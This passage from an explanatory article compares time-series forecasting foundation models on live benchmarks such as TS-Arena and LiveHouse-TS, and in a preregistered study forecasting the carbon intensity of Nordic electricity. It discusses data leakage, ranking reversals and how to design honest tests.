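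The models rank differently by average error. TiRex had the lowest MASE at 0.682, compared with 0.732 for Chronos-2. But TiRex's average starts in late May and Chronos-2's in mid-October, so part of the difference may come from the months each average covers. The Elo ratings use only rounds in which both models took part, so they are the better comparison here.

The leading models' ratings have margins of about 70 to 100 points, which the developers calculated by replaying the same rounds in 500 random orders. The margins measure how much a rating depends on the order of the rounds, but not how much it might have differed if other months had been used.

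*LiveHouse-TS* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea beyond energy, with 17 data sets from 11 domains, including river levels, air quality, shared bikes and Wikipedia page views. The platform scores each model only on values released after the model joined. Because models join at different times, it compares them over a common day, week or month, or only on tasks they share.

Wen and colleagues report results for one month and the ten data sets that had no gaps. They compared eight pretrained models with four classical methods, using average ranks from 1 (best) to 12 (worst). These are the ranks of five of them:

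| Model | Rank by root mean squared error | Rank by CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-2.5 | 3.30 | 9.20 |
| Chronos-2 | 3.80 | 7.25 |
| Moirai-2.0 | 4.70 | 2.30 |
| ARIMA (classical) | 7.45 | 8.70 |
| Toto-1.0 | 10.70 | 2.95 |

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) measures the accuracy of a forecast's full probability distribution rather than of a single value. On three older benchmarks with fixed test sets, Chronos-2 ranked first by this score, with TiRex and TimesFM-2.5 close behind. In the live month, Moirai-2.0 and Toto-1.0 led, while Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5 ranked lowest among the pretrained models.

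Wen and colleagues conclude that fixed benchmarks fail to show how well models cope with changing conditions, but the evidence is still limited. TimesFM-2.5 and Chronos-2 remained the two best models by root mean squared error, so the reversal applies only to the probabilistic forecasts. Over four weekly snapshots, these two models and two others each led the CRPS ranking at some point. The live data came from different series as well as a different period, so the reversal cannot show that leakage inflated the older scores.

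If the bicycle shop picks the model at the top of a live ranking, that model's past error probably understates its future error a little. But unlike a fixed test set, a live platform keeps producing new rounds, so the shop can choose a model using the rounds up to September and measure its error on those from October onwards.

Live tests are too slow for most development work. A developer who wants to compare 50 versions of a three-day forecast would have to wait three days for a single round, which is a very small sample. With fixed data, the developer can have an answer the same afternoon. Shchur and colleagues offer a subset of 20 tasks for this purpose, and TS-Arena's developers publish an archive of past rounds every quarter for offline experiments. It therefore makes sense to develop a model on fixed data and confirm the result in live rounds.

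### A test after release is not yet a live test

*Zero-shot time-series foundation models against the Khepri v1.5 baselines* (Nicolaysen, 2026) combines a large historical test with a small one that the models could not have seen. It compares three pretrained models with SARIMA, a seasonal extension of autoregression, and with gradient boosting, which sums the predictions of many small decision trees. The models forecast the carbon intensity of electricity, in grams of CO₂ equivalent per kilowatt-hour, up to 96 hours ahead in nine price zones in Norway and Sweden.

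Before running any of the pretrained models, Nicolaysen fixed the design and the analysis code and secured them with a digital timestamp. The plan included the smallest difference that each test could detect 80% of the time, calculated from how much the errors of the two older methods had differed in 2025. These are the average percentage errors, with the detectable difference in percentage points:

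| Test period | Forecast origins | Pretrained models | SARIMA | Gradient boosting | Detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 361 | 6.2–6.4% | 7.6% | 7.3% | 0.41 |
| 16 to 29 October 2026 | 14 | 8.0–8.5% | 9.3% | 9.2% | 2.99 |

The 2025 test clearly favoured the pretrained models, but leakage could have contributed. Two of them belong to the Timestral family, which came out on 15 October 2026 with no information about its training data. The second test therefore starts the next day.

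In the second test, the pretrained models led by 0.73 to 1.33 percentage points. All six differences were smaller than the detectable difference of 2.99 points, so Nicolaysen reported every comparison as "not determined", as the plan required. Four of the six would have counted as significant at the usual 5% level. The threshold was probably too strict, because the pretrained models' lead varied less from day to day than the gap between the two older methods had. But 14 overlapping forecasts are too few for a reliable significance test. With the rule fixed in advance, Nicolaysen could not pick the more flattering reading after seeing the results.

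The October data had weaknesses too. In one zone the carbon intensity did not change during the whole test, so almost every method had an error of zero. In another, more than half of the hourly values were missing and were filled in, and forecasts were scored against the filled values. The pretrained models were also ahead in the six zones without filled values, by 0.98 to 1.66 points.

If leakage had produced the lead in 2025, the lead should have shrunk in October 2026. Nicolaysen compared the two leads and found changes ranging from a gain of 0.08 points to a loss of 0.39, none large enough to cross the planned threshold for possible leakage. But with so few forecasts, the comparison could easily have missed moderate leakage, and a real change in the electricity system could have hidden the effect of leakage or produced a similar one.

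Nicolaysen distinguishes this second test from a live one. The October values came after the models' release, so the models cannot have trained on them. But Nicolaysen made the forecasts in November, when the outcomes were already available. The tests differ in what they rule out:

| Test | Could the model have trained on the test values? | Could people have seen the outcomes before the forecasts? |
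|---|---|---|
| Fixed public benchmark | Yes | Yes |
| Past data from after the model's release | No | Yes |
| Forecasts registered before the outcome | No | No |

A timestamped plan makes any later change to the method visible, which limits what people can do with outcomes they have seen. It cannot prevent them from designing the plan around outcomes they saw before writing it.

Nicolaysen has also started a live test. Each day, within a few hours of midnight UTC, a program forecasts the 96 hours from midnight and stores the forecasts with a timestamp, while most of those hours are still to come. It records any day it misses and never fills the gap later. The same locked code will analyse the results, but the plan sets no date for the analysis. An analyst who can watch the errors accumulate could still end the test when the results look favourable, so a fixed end date would make the test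 stronger.
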